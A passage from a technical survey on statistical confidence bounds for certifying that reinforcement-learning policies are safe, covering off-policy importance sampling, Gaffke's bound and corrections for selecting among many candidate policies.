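Both the t-test and the bootstrap fail completely when the sample contains no violations. The sample's standard deviation is then zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the violation rate is also zero. The bootstrap gives the same bound because every resample contains only zeros. If the tumour classifier with the 0.1% limit actually misses 1%, it will have no misses in 100 test cases 37% of the time, and both methods would certify it each time.

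In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) calculated how often each type of 95% interval contains the true mean when costs are 0, ½ or 1, using 3,321 different sets of probabilities. In the worst case, the t interval contained it only 6% of the time with 5 observations, 12% with 10 and 31% with 30. These figures match a distribution in which one value has a probability of 1/80, the smallest step on his grid, and the interval misses the mean whenever that value doesn't occur. With a finer grid, the worst-case coverage would be even lower. Costs have this kind of distribution when serious harm is rare, though it would be extreme for exam marks or survey ratings.

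### The dispute over approximate bounds

Thomas and colleagues defend the t-test and the bootstrap, and call algorithms that rely on them "semi-safe". Every certificate already assumes that future episodes will resemble past ones. With many episodes, they argue, that assumption may be further from the truth than the assumption that an average is normally distributed. They add that medical researchers routinely rely on the bootstrap when the stakes are high. The practical gain can also be large, since the bootstrap certified improvements with as few as 50 episodes in their experiments.

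The argument works when episodes are plentiful and the harm is common. In the running example, the t-test would allow 66 violations, one more than the exact bound, and a policy just over the limit would pass 5.5% of the time. Few users would care about the extra half percentage point. But the approximation also gains little over the exact bound here, raising the reward only from 0.635 to 0.638.

The defence fails when harms are rare, because the error can be many times δ and can't be detected from the data. Phan and colleagues show a distribution whose sample average is still visibly skewed at a sample size of 80, although a common rule of thumb allows the t-test for samples larger than 30. They note that with importance weights the skew can persist in much larger samples. A user who can choose only among approximate bounds therefore has to judge the tail of the distribution, where the sample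 is least informative.

### Tighter guarantees for small samples

Until recently, the alternative was a guaranteed bound that was often too loose to be useful. Phan and colleagues partly solved this problem with a new family of bounds. The user picks a rule that ranks possible samples from low to high. The method then considers every sample that ranks no higher than the observed one and calculates how large the true mean behind each could be. One member of the family is never looser than Anderson's bound, which in turn is never looser than Hoeffding's for δ up to 0.5. Another gives the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no data. The calculation requires solving thousands of small optimisation problems, but this took a few seconds for samples of 50.

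An older bound, which Norbert Gaffke suggested in 2005, performed even better, but he couldn't prove it valid. To bound the expected cost from above when costs lie between 0 and 1, the user adds one imaginary episode with a cost of 1 to the $n$ real ones. The user then takes a weighted average of the $n+1$ costs, using random weights that sum to one, with every combination equally likely. The bound is the value that this average stays below with probability 1 − δ, estimated over many draws of the weights.

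Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that the bound is valid for every sample size and every distribution in the range. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, then showed that its margin matches that of the normal approximation in large samples. For yes-or-no costs, it equals the exact binomial bound. A user with graded costs, such as the share of a day that a patient spends with low blood sugar, can now get a bound as good as that of a user who only counts violations.

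Abraham compared the guaranteed bounds in small samples by averaging the width of each method's 95% interval over his grid of distributions. An interval of width 1 covers the whole range, so it gives no information.

| Interval | Width, n = 10 | Width, n = 30 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.472 | 0.268 | 95.4% |
| Anderson | 0.648 | 0.426 | 99.1% |
| Hoeffding | 0.728 | 0.470 | 99.1% |
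| Empirical Bernstein | 1.000 | 0.847 | 100% |
| Student's t | 0.451 | 0.251 | 31.4% |

Gaffke's interval is also 17 to 20% shorter than one based on betting, a method covered later with repeated testing. The t interval is only 4 to 6% shorter than Gaffke's and lacks its guarantee, so the case for approximate bounds is now weak when the costs are independent and have a known range. Most reinforcement learning experiments with guaranteed bounds predate the proof, so their margins were wider than they would need to be today.

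The table also helps settle a disagreement about Anderson's bound. Phan and colleagues describe it as usually much tighter than empirical Bernstein, while the off-policy evaluation paper calls it looser for data without long tails. With 30 observations, Anderson's interval is half as wide as empirical Bernstein's. In the running example, with 1,000 episodes and a low variance, empirical Bernstein is tighter, allowing 52 violations compared with 41 under Anderson's bound.

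With 1,000 observations, a bound that adapts to the data can give a much narrower interval than Hoeffding's. Ming and colleagues report an average width of 0.037 for Gaffke's interval when the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and 0.011 when they cluster tightly around the middle. Hoeffding's two-sided interval would be 0.086 wide in both cases.

Even Gaffke's bound leaves some of the accepted risk unused. Ming and colleagues applied the underlying test to samples of 30 from seven distributions with long upper tails, which corresponds to using a 95% lower bound on returns. The error rate was between 1.6% and 2.8%, about half of the 5% the user accepted, whereas the gamma simulation produced no errors. This lower bound only requires the returns to be non-negative, so it does not depend on the billion-fold range that ruined Hoeffding's bound on Mountain Car.

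Gaffke's bound will be difficult to improve. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that no valid bound can be tighter if it ranks samples in the same order. Ming and colleagues found a valid test that is sometimes stronger than Gaffke's, but for more than two observations it differs only in exceptional cases, and they don't regard it as a practical replacement.

### How to choose, and how a bad choice shows

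For yes-or-no costs measured on fresh episodes, the exact binomial bound is the obvious choice. For graded costs in a known range, Gaffke's bound is the best of the guaranteed bounds compared here. Abraham's software calculates it in less than a millisecond when the costs take a limited number of known values. Hoeffding's inequality is useful for planning because, before any costs are known, it shows how many episodes will be enough. Empirical Bernstein is a reasonable choice when the sample is large and the user wants a simple formula, for example to predict the margins of thousands of policies during the search.

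The user should choose the bound before looking at the test data. If they try several and report whichever one certifies the candidate, the total probability of a wrong release can exceed δ. The one exception is switching from Hoeffding's test to the exact binomial test after a failure. Every record that passes the first also passes the second, so the error probability is still at most δ. This limit isn't guaranteed when the user switches to a bound that is tighter for some samples and looser for others.

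Some bad choices show up in the bound. An upper bound above the highest possible cost, or a lower bound below the lowest possible return, means the method is too loose for the data. An upper bound of exactly zero on a harm that could happen means the method isn't valid for that harm.

A simulation can show whether a bound is too loose or unsafe in less obvious cases. The user invents a policy whose expected cost is just over the limit, draws many artificial test sets for it and counts how often it passes. If it almost never passes, the error rate is far below the allowed δ, and a tighter bound would certify more policies from the same data. If it passes in more than a fraction δ of the test sets, the bound isn't safe for costs of that kind. The artificial costs should include rare, large harms that the real sample doesn't contain, because the t-test and the bootstrap miss those. The simulation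 can't prove that an approximate bound is valid, because it covers only the distributions the user tried.

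## Testing a new policy on data from the old one

The exact binomial bound and the small margins in the running example depend on test episodes produced by the candidate. When all the episodes come from the baseline, the user needs importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline does. This method requires no model of the patients or customers, but it widens the margin of error, which grows quickly as the candidate differs more from the baseline.

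### How the weights work

Suppose a website shows advertisement A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, and a candidate policy would reverse these shares. Visitors click on A 1% of the time and on B 2% of the time. Each recorded visitor who saw A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each who saw B gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted click rate is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 1% + 0.2 × 4 × 2% = 1.8%, which is the rate the candidate would achieve.

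When an episode contains $T$ decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the candidate takes the recorded action $a_t$ in the situation $s_t$, and $\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the same probability for the baseline. The chance of an episode also depends on how the patient or customer responds to each action, but the probabilities of these responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel out. The user therefore needs only the records and the baseline's action probabilities. If $R$ is the return of an episode, the average of $\rho R$ over many baseline episodes approaches the candidate's expected return, provided the baseline has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take.

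If the baseline never takes some of those actions, the data contain nothing about their results. Thomas and colleagues prove that the weighted returns then average less than the candidate's true return, as long as returns can't be negative, so a lower bound on the return remains valid. Underestimating costs, however, is dangerous. If the candidate sometimes prescribes a drug that the baseline never does, no recorded episode includes the harm from that drug, and the estimated cost is too low.

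### Why long episodes narrow the certified set

A ratio of 1.2 at every step gives a weight of 38 after 20 steps and 83 million after 100. Weights this large are rare because the average weight is always 1, but a single one can dominate the estimate. A sample without any tends to give an estimate that is too low.

If a baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and a candidate prefers one of them 60% to 40%, the ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8 and the average squared weight is $1.04^T$. Dividing the number of recorded episodes by this average gives a rough effective sample size, the number of episodes run with the candidate that would be equally informative. The first two results columns in the table are for this candidate. The last column shows how strongly a candidate could prefer one action and still have an effective sample size of 100 from 1,000 recorded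 episodes.

| Steps | Largest weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 episodes | Strongest preference for one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 962 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 822 | 88% |
| 20 | 38 | 456 | 67% |
| 100 | 83 million | 20 | 58% |

In the earlier sections, every candidate needed roughly the same margin, so the certified set contained the policies that cleared the safety limit by that margin. With importance weights, a candidate must also behave similarly to the baseline. One that behaves very differently fails the test however safe it is, and the user loses any extra reward it would have earned.

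The certified set grows slowly as episodes are added. With 20 steps, 10,000 episodes raise the strongest preference in the example from 67% to 75%, and 100,000 raise it to 82%. A candidate that always takes the same action has a nonzero weight in only about one in a million episodes, so the user would need about 105 million episodes for an effective sample of 100.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the general rule that, if no ratio at a single step exceeds $C_A$, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C_A^T$. This number stays manageable only if $C_A$ is within about $1/T$ of 1, which limits the method to candidates very close to the baseline. Researchers call this the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. Jiang and Xie add that in one-step problems, such as choosing a news article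 for a visitor, companies often add a little uniform randomness to the running policy so that they can use its data to evaluate other policies. The randomness lowers reward now but reduces the amount of data needed for the later test.

### Capping the weighted returns

In the previous section's Mountain Car comparison, Hoeffding's inequality and empirical Bernstein failed because of huge weights that were possible but never occurred. Thomas and colleagues had obtained the candidate by changing the baseline in a direction that should raise its return. The largest ratio at a single step was about 3, and episodes had up to 20 steps, so a weight could exceed two billion.

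Their solution was to replace every weighted return above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself. This can only lower the average, so a lower confidence bound for the capped returns is also a valid lower bound for the original ones. The range of the data is now $c$ instead of two billion. Applying empirical Bernstein to the capped values $Y_i = \min(\rho_i R_i, c)$, with average $\bar{Y}$ and sample variance $s_Y^2$, gives the bound

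$$\bar{Y} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

A high threshold $c$ makes the last term large, while a low one removes too much of the real return. On Mountain Car the best value was about 100, which made the last term only 0.009. The proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the test data, so the procedure sets aside a twentieth of the episodes, uses them to predict the bound for each possible $c$, and applies the best choice to the rest. Thomas and colleagues call this method ad hoc. If episodes come from several older policies, each can have its own threshold.

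On the Mountain Car data, the cap raised empirical Bernstein's lower bound from −129,703 to 0.154. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes newer bounds that instead limit large weights by smoothing the ratios logarithmically. These bounds remain valid when the user selects a policy with them.

### How much data an advertiser needed

Thomas and colleagues also tested the capped bound on a simulator that Adobe built from the records of a large company's website. The policy picks one of two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor, and each click earns a reward of 1. Clicks are rare, so most episodes have a return of zero. The true expected return was about 0.0765 clicks per visitor for the baseline and 0.086 for the candidate, which is 12% higher.

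With two million baseline episodes, the 95% lower bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With five million it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million episodes. The researchers then ran the candidate for another million episodes and computed the bound from all six million. The paper reports this bound as 0.81, almost certainly a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 would be nine times the candidate's true return.

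A user who only wants a policy no worse than the baseline can switch after two million episodes and will get the full 12% improvement. But only about a twentieth of that improvement is guaranteed at that point, and Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed gain may not justify the cost of switching. At five million episodes, the guaranteed gain is 40% of the true gain.

Most of this data requirement comes from the weights. If clicks are roughly independent, the ordinary empirical Bernstein bound would need only about 34,000 visitors who saw the candidate policy to certify the improvement. The website has several hundred thousand visitors a day, so a trial of that size would take a few hours, whereas collecting two million baseline episodes takes about a week. An advertiser could reasonably prefer the trial, but a hospital might not want to test an uncertified policy on patients.

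### Limits on harm are harder to certify

The cap works only for lower bounds on quantities that can't be negative. Capping weighted costs would lower the estimated harm and could make an unsafe policy pass. For costs between 0 and 1, the user can instead treat $1 - \text{cost}$ as the return. If the expected return is at least $L$, the expected cost is at most $1 - L$. This also handles actions that the baseline never takes, because their missing episodes count as if they were all harmful.

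The solution gives a wide margin when harm is rare. Suppose the 60/40 candidate has a violation rate of 5% over episodes of 20 steps, the weights are unrelated to the violations, and the limit is 0.08 as in the running example. Weighted costs are zero in most episodes and have a standard deviation of 0.33. Weighted values of $1 - \text{cost}$ are almost never zero, so they vary as much as the weights do, with a standard deviation of 1.09. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, even the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.056, compared with 0.011 for episodes run with the candidate. The candidate is safe, but its upper bound would average 0.106, so it would usually fail.

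*Bootstrapping with Models* reports that, in preliminary experiments, bootstrapped bounds were overconfident until the researchers rescaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1. Most importance weights are close to zero and pull the estimate towards zero. This makes the estimate conservative if zero is the worst possible return, but too high if zero is the best.

### Self-normalised weights

A simple improvement is to weight each reward only by the product of the ratios up to its own step, because later actions can't affect it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the formula. The variance can still grow exponentially with the horizon, because rewards near the end of an episode are weighted by almost the full product.

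Self-normalised importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. The estimate is then a weighted average of the observed returns, so it can't fall outside their range. Normalising this way also removes the extra variance from using $1 - \text{cost}$, because the estimates for cost and $1 - \text{cost}$ always add up to 1. In the example above, the standard deviation would be about 0.32 with either one.

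The drawback is that the estimate is biased towards the baseline's return. With a single episode, the estimate is that episode's return, whatever its weight, so on average it equals the baseline's return. As the sample grows, it moves towards the candidate's. *Bootstrapping with Models* argues that this bias is harmless when testing whether the candidate beats the baseline, because it doesn't make a worse candidate look better than the baseline. The argument doesn't apply to a separate limit on harm. In the running example, the baseline causes violations in 2% of episodes and the limit is 8%, so the bias makes an unsafe candidate look safer.

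Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, found a guaranteed lower bound that corrects for this bias in one-step problems:

$$B\,(\hat{v} - \varepsilon) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the self-normalised estimate, $\varepsilon$ allows for the random choice of actions, and the last term allows for the random arrival of visitors or patients. The factor $B$ corrects the bias; it is at most 1 and falls as the candidate differs more from the baseline. To calculate $\varepsilon$ and $B$, the computer repeatedly redraws the baseline's actions in the recorded situations, which is possible because the user knows the baseline's probabilities.

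In a simulation with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, this bound was considerably tighter than three other guaranteed bounds at error probabilities δ up to 0.1. All four were below the true value in all 100 repetitions. An approximate bound based on empirical likelihood came much closer to the true value, but at small δ it exceeded that value more often than δ allows.

Kuzborskij and colleagues later found a mistake in their proof. The corrected version requires that in every situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing, as when a program picks the right label for an image. Advertising doesn't fit, since a visitor may ignore both advertisements. They leave problems with several steps to future work, so this bound doesn't yet help when the main difficulty is the length of the horizon.

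### Bounds based on value functions

Jiang and Xie use a very simple problem to show how importance sampling wastes data. The problem has one situation and two actions, and the baseline picks between the actions at random. A moderate number of steps is enough to learn what each action earns, which determines the return of every policy. Importance sampling still needs exponentially many episodes to evaluate a policy that always takes the same action, because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

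Methods that use the situation, or state, can avoid this. Marginal importance sampling, for example, uses the ratio of how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. In the simple problem this ratio is 2 or 0, however long the episodes are. But the user has to estimate the ratios, and *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that the result can be imprecise if the candidate often visits combinations that are rare in the data.

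Another approach estimates a value function, $q(s,a)$, the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the candidate. For a correct value function, $q(s,a)$ equals, on average, the immediate reward plus the value at the next step, usually discounted a little for the delay. The user can check any proposed function against this rule on every recorded step.

*Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) turns this check into a confidence interval. The method combines the inconsistencies at all steps into one number, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. For the true value function, this number exceeds a threshold proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ with probability at most δ, where $n$ is the number of steps rather than episodes. The interval runs from the lowest to the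 highest expected return among the functions that stay below the threshold. The threshold grows in proportion to the largest possible total reward instead of exponentially with the horizon. The method doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities, and the episodes don't have to be independent.

In exchange, the user has to choose a class of functions and assume that it contains the true one. Feng and colleagues prove that without such a restriction the interval is infinite, unless the data cover practically every starting state. They call the user's assumption "un-checkable". Tests can reject some classes that fit the data badly, but they can't confirm that a class is large enough. A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but it also widens the interval.

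They tested the method on two standard control problems and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, using 500 to 10,000 recorded steps. With δ = 0.1, their intervals always contained the true return and were much narrower than those from importance sampling. The observed error rate stayed close to zero even at high values of δ, so these intervals were also wider than the accepted risk required. Bootstrapped intervals from a popular method of fitting value functions were narrower still, but on the pendulum problem they missed the true return in every trial.

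### Bootstrapping with a learned model

A user can also learn a model of the environment from the recorded episodes and run the candidate in it. To get a confidence bound, *Bootstrapping with Models* resamples the episodes many times, fits a new model to each resample and simulates the candidate in each model. The 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of the simulated returns fall below. (A later section covers methods that use a learned model to construct a safe policy.)

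This approach still works when importance sampling can't be used. Medical records, for example, may show treatments and results but not how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. The approach also suits candidate policies that always take the same action in the same state, because importance sampling gives an episode zero weight if even one recorded action differs from the candidate's. On both test problems in the paper, bootstrapping with a suitable model gave a tight bound with less data than bootstrapping with importance weights alone.

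The bound can be wrong for two reasons. If the data contain no example of an action in some state, the model's prediction there is a guess, and a pessimistic guess keeps the bound conservative. A more serious problem arises when the type of model can't represent the real environment, because more data don't correct the error. On CliffWorld, a simulated course with cliffs, the researchers fitted polynomial models to an environment that followed different rules, and the lower bound quickly settled at a value that was too low. That error was harmless, but the researchers point out that a wrong model can just as well produce a bound that is too high.

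The bootstrap can't detect such an error because it measures only how much the models differ, and they all share the error. Suppose a candidate's true return is 0.60 and the safety limit is 0.63, but models of the chosen type predict 0.66 on average, with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 episodes, the 95% lower bound is above the limit in 15% of data sets, and the user releases an unsafe policy. With 1,000 episodes this happens in 60% of data sets, and with 10,000 in almost all. Collecting more data makes the certificate less reliable here, although δ is still nominally 0.05.

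The paper derives an upper limit on the model's bias, but this limit depends on the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound. It is more useful as a diagnostic. The user can measure the model's prediction errors on held-out episodes and apply importance weights, so that errors on the trajectories the candidate policy is likely to follow count most.

A compromise called the weighted doubly robust estimator uses the model to reduce the variance of self-normalised importance sampling. Its estimate approaches the true return as data accumulate even if the model is wrong, but a bad model can still loosen the bound. On CliffWorld, it did worse than self-normalised importance sampling alone until the sample was large. With small samples, it is also still biased towards the baseline. *Bootstrapping with Models* recommends this estimator when the model's quality is unknown,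 but importance sampling with a guaranteed inequality when safety must be strict and there is enough data.

### When the data lack the state

Value functions and learned models avoid the curse of horizon by using the state, which the records may not contain. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that without the state, even the best possible estimator can need exponentially many episodes. In the example, two corridors look identical. At each step, a policy can continue in its current corridor or pass through a gate into a corridor it chooses, and only the final reward depends on which corridor it ends in. The candidate policy always continues, so its return depends on where the first step leads, which is unknown.

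The baseline takes every action with a probability of at least 1/6, but most of its episodes pass through a gate that erases any trace of the first step. With 24 steps, only about one episode in 22,000 is informative. Estimating the candidate's return to within 1/8 with 90% confidence takes 43 episodes with 4 steps and 143,982 with 24. A tighter inequality cannot reduce these numbers, because they assume the best estimator and full knowledge of everything except the first step.

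Different data can reduce the number of episodes needed. If the record showed the corridor after the first step, four episodes would be enough at any horizon, and seven would be enough if the user ran the candidate policy itself. Jajoo designed the problem as a worst case and doesn't claim that ordinary navigation tasks are this hard.

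## Choosing among many candidate policies

The margins in the previous sections apply to a single candidate that the user picked before seeing the test data. Users usually have many candidates, such as saved versions of a model from different stages of training, or one policy at a hundred settings of a parameter. A user who tests them all and releases the one with the best results no longer has the guarantee.

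### How selection breaks the guarantee

Two tests, each with error probability δ, can release an unsafe policy with probability up to 2δ, as Thomas's example of two unsafe policies showed. The probability reaches 2δ when the two tests never err on the same data set. If each candidate has its own test episodes, the errors are independent and the probability is $1-(1-\delta)^2$, or 9.75% at δ = 0.05. Two nearly identical policies tested on the same episodes pass or fail together, so the probability stays close to δ.

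The problem grows quickly with the number of candidates. In the running example, a policy just over the limit passes the exact binomial test in 4.2% of draws. Among ten such policies with separate test episodes, at least one passes in 35% of draws, and among a hundred, at least one almost always passes.

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which every departure from the baseline policy did harm. Picking the policy with the highest estimated gain, without a safety test, led to a policy worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time.

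A certificate looks the same whether its policy was the only one tested or the only one of a hundred to pass. Anyone judging a certificate should therefore ask how many candidates the user tested, including the ones that failed.

### Dividing δ among the candidates

The simplest repair uses the union bound: the chance of any of several errors is at most the sum of their chances. If the user tests each of $k$ candidates with error probability δ/k, the total is at most δ, however the tests are related. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. It widens Hoeffding's margin by a factor of

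$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\ln(1/\delta)}},$$

which at δ = 0.05 is 1.59 for 100 candidates and 2.37 for a million. The table applies the correction to the running example, with $n$ test episodes for each candidate and, as before, estimates equal to the true values.

| Candidates | Margin compared with one candidate | Reward, Hoeffding, n = 1,000 | Reward, Hoeffding, n = 10,000 | Reward, exact bound, n = 1,000 |
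|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.564 | 0.643 | 0.635 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.526 | 0.631 | 0.614 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 0.500 (fallback) | 0.622 | 0.596 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 0.500 (fallback) | 0.613 | 0.584 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.37 | 0.500 (fallback) | 0.593 | 0.551 |

The margin depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. With the exact bound, going from one candidate to 100 reduces the reward by 0.039, and going from 100 to a million reduces it by another 0.045. Correcting for multiple candidates is most harmful when the user is already close to the fallback threshold, as with Hoeffding's inequality and 1,000 episodes. The correction matters less at high confidence levels. At δ = 0.001, 100 candidates widen Hoeffding's margin by only 29%.

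The number of test episodes needed can be a bigger problem than the margin. Running 100 candidates separately for 1,000 episodes each takes 100,000 episodes. The user can instead evaluate all the candidates on the same records with importance weights, though those weights also widen the margin.

In return, the user gets a certified set and a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in it is safe. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn then Test*, the user can pick any policy from this set by any criterion, even one estimated from the test data. For example, the user can release the certified policy with the highest estimated reward without further correction.

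The user has to fix the list of candidates before seeing the test data. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), which describes a method for training groups of cooperating agents, follows this rule by training one candidate for each step size on a grid before drawing the validation episodes. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, the lower bounds have to hold simultaneously for every N on the grid because the procedure picks N from that grid.

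Holm's method certifies every policy that the plain union bound would certify, and sometimes more, without weakening the guarantee. It ranks the candidates by the strength of their test results, then tests the strongest at δ/k, the next at δ/(k − 1) and so on, until one fails.

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used Holm's method to choose among 24 configurations of a language model. Each certificate was a floor, meaning a score that at least 90% of a configuration's answers reach when graded by a jury of five AI models. The study used 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration and 2,500 fresh prompts to test the floors. Over 500 trials, the best floor certified by Holm's method was 1.5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the best one certified by the plain union bound. Holm's floor was correct in 96.4% of trials, against a target of 95%. The guarantee covers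 the jury's scores, which may differ from people's judgments of safety.

### Infinitely many policies

The setting $a$ in the running example can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many candidates and δ/k is zero. One solution is to cover the class with a finite set of policies. A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 settings, and every other setting is within 0.005 of one of them, so their violation rates differ by at most 0.0005. The user can apply the union bound to the 101 settings and add 0.0005 to the margin to account for the settings in between. The number of policies needed for a given closeness is called the covering number. To use this method, the user must know how quickly harm can change between neighbouring policies.

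The covering number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A policy with ten such parameters needs $101^{10}$ grid points, which makes Hoeffding's margin about four times as wide as for one candidate. For a neural network with a million parameters, the margin would be more than 1,200 times as wide, and it would take about 1.5 billion episodes to match the margin that 1,000 episodes give for one candidate.

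Other measures count only differences that the test data can reveal. The growth function is based on the number of different cost records that the policies in a class can produce on $n$ test cases. For policies that choose between two actions, this number is limited by the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of choices. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that contain $d\ln(n/d)$ where a finite class would have $\ln k$. Ignoring constants, with $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is like correcting for $10^{20}$ candidates.

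Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a bound that holds for a whole class at once and carefully optimised its constants, but it was heavily conservative with fewer than about 100,000 cases. In a simulation with 1,000 settings and 5,000 cases, it certified nothing at a limit where the union bound certified part of the range. They point out that such a bound solves a harder problem than necessary, since the user needs only one good policy.

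### Testing a single candidate on held-out data

Splitting the data lets the search compare any number of candidates, even infinitely many, because only one is tested. Testing on four fifths of the data widens Hoeffding's margin by 12%, and testing on half widens it by 41%. At δ = 0.05, a union bound on the full data widens it by 11% for two candidates and 17% for three. The four-fifths split therefore gives a narrower margin than a union bound when three or more candidates share the test data. At the same δ, an even split widens the margin exactly as much as a union bound over 20 candidates.

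The less visible effect of splitting the data is a worse candidate. Suppose the user of the running example puts 200 of each setting's 1,000 episodes into the search and 800 into the test. The exact bound then allows 51 violations, or 6.4%, so the ideal candidate is $a = 0.44$, which earns 0.631, hardly less than the 0.635 without a split. But when a violation rate near 6% is estimated from 200 episodes, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, which corresponds to an error of 0.17 in $a$. If the search errs upwards by that amount, it proposes $a = 0.61$, which is slightly unsafe and passes about 4% of the time, so the user almost always keeps the baseline. If it errs downwards by the same amount, it proposes $a = 0.27$, which almost always passes and earns 0.581. The search should therefore aim below 0.44, especially since chance variation in the test means that even the ideal candidate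 passes only about half the time.

Thomas and colleagues ran into this problem in their policy-improvement experiments. With few episodes, the search tended to find a policy that was predicted to pass easily but then failed the test. To counter this, they kept the candidate close to the baseline by mixing the two policies. They chose the mixing share by cross-validation, which repeatedly searches on most of the search data and checks the result on the rest. On Mountain Car, with their strictest test, this reduced the episodes needed for a certified improvement from 900 to 400. With plenty of data, the extra computation was not worthwhile.

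A user can also combine the two repairs by sending a short list of candidates to the test. Sawarni and colleagues had the search produce five candidates that left different numbers of patients to the baseline, and tested each at δ/5. In simulations, a single candidate did better with up to 500 records, and the short list did better with 1,000 or more. Under their normal approximation, dividing δ by five widens the margin by 41%, which probably explains why the short list did worse with small samples. Its advantage with larger samples may come partly from leaving patients to the baseline, which the single candidate never did.

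### Testing in a fixed order

A user who knows in advance which candidates are most likely to be safe does not need to divide δ. In the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues call fixed sequence testing, the user orders the candidates without looking at the test data, usually from the safest to the most aggressive. The user then tests each candidate in turn at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every candidate that passed.

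This works because the procedure can certify an unsafe policy only if it certifies the first unsafe one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. If that policy fails, the procedure never tests the ones after it.

In the running example, suppose the candidates are $a = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1.0$, each with its own 1,000 test episodes. The exact test allows 65 violations in a fixed order but only 58 with a union bound over ten candidates. The chances of passing each test in a fixed order are:

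| Setting $a$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Chance of passing | over 99.9% | 98% | 77% | 29% | 4% |

Testing the settings in a fixed order and releasing the last one that passes gives an average reward of 0.619 over many draws. Using the union bound and releasing the most aggressive setting that passes gives 0.605. The fixed order also saves data, since testing stops after about five tests on average, while the union bound requires all ten.

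Testing candidates in a bad order can make the method miss ones that would have passed. If the user starts with $a = 1$, where 12% of episodes contain a violation, the first test fails and the user keeps the baseline, although several other settings would have passed. The safest candidate isn't always the best one to start with. When the test is for an improvement over the baseline, a candidate that hardly differs from it may have a gain too small to detect.

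Chance failures also end the search. About 1.5% of the time $a = 0.3$ fails, and the user is left with $a = 0.2$ even if $a = 0.4$ would have passed. A finer grid makes such failures more likely. With 100 settings, each with its own test episodes, the average reward falls from 0.619 to about 0.612. A union bound over the same 100 settings gives a slightly higher reward, about 0.621, because many safe settings could each pass by luck. However, it needs 100,000 episodes, while testing in a fixed order needs only about 38,000. If all the settings share the same test cases, neighbouring settings tend to pass or fail together, so a finer grid does little harm.

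Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on a program that labels the objects in photographs, with 1,001 possible thresholds for including a label. On average, no more than half of an image's labels could be wrong. The median image got six labels when the thresholds were tested in a fixed order and five with the union bound, which divides δ by 1,001.

They also describe variants for users who are less sure of the order. The user can start at, say, 20 points on the list and test from each at δ/20, or learn the order from a separate part of the data. A more general version gives each candidate a share of δ and, when a candidate is certified, passes its share to its neighbours. In an experiment with two settings and about a million combinations, this version broke the limits in 10% of runs at δ = 0.1, which is all of the accepted risk.

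*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also searches from safe to aggressive policies and requires every policy along the way to stay within the limit. Its guarantee is on the average risk over data sets rather than at a confidence level. A later section covers guarantees of that kind.

### Correlated candidates

Similar policies tested on the same episodes have largely the same errors, which the union bound counts many times. A joint test avoids this by calculating how often the largest of the correlated errors would exceed a given margin. Suppose the estimates for any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9 and the normal approximation holds. At δ = 0.05, a single candidate needs a margin of 1.64 standard errors. With ten candidates, the margin is 2.58 under the union bound and about 2.08 under the joint test. With 100 candidates, it is 3.29 under the union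 bound and about 2.37 under the joint test.

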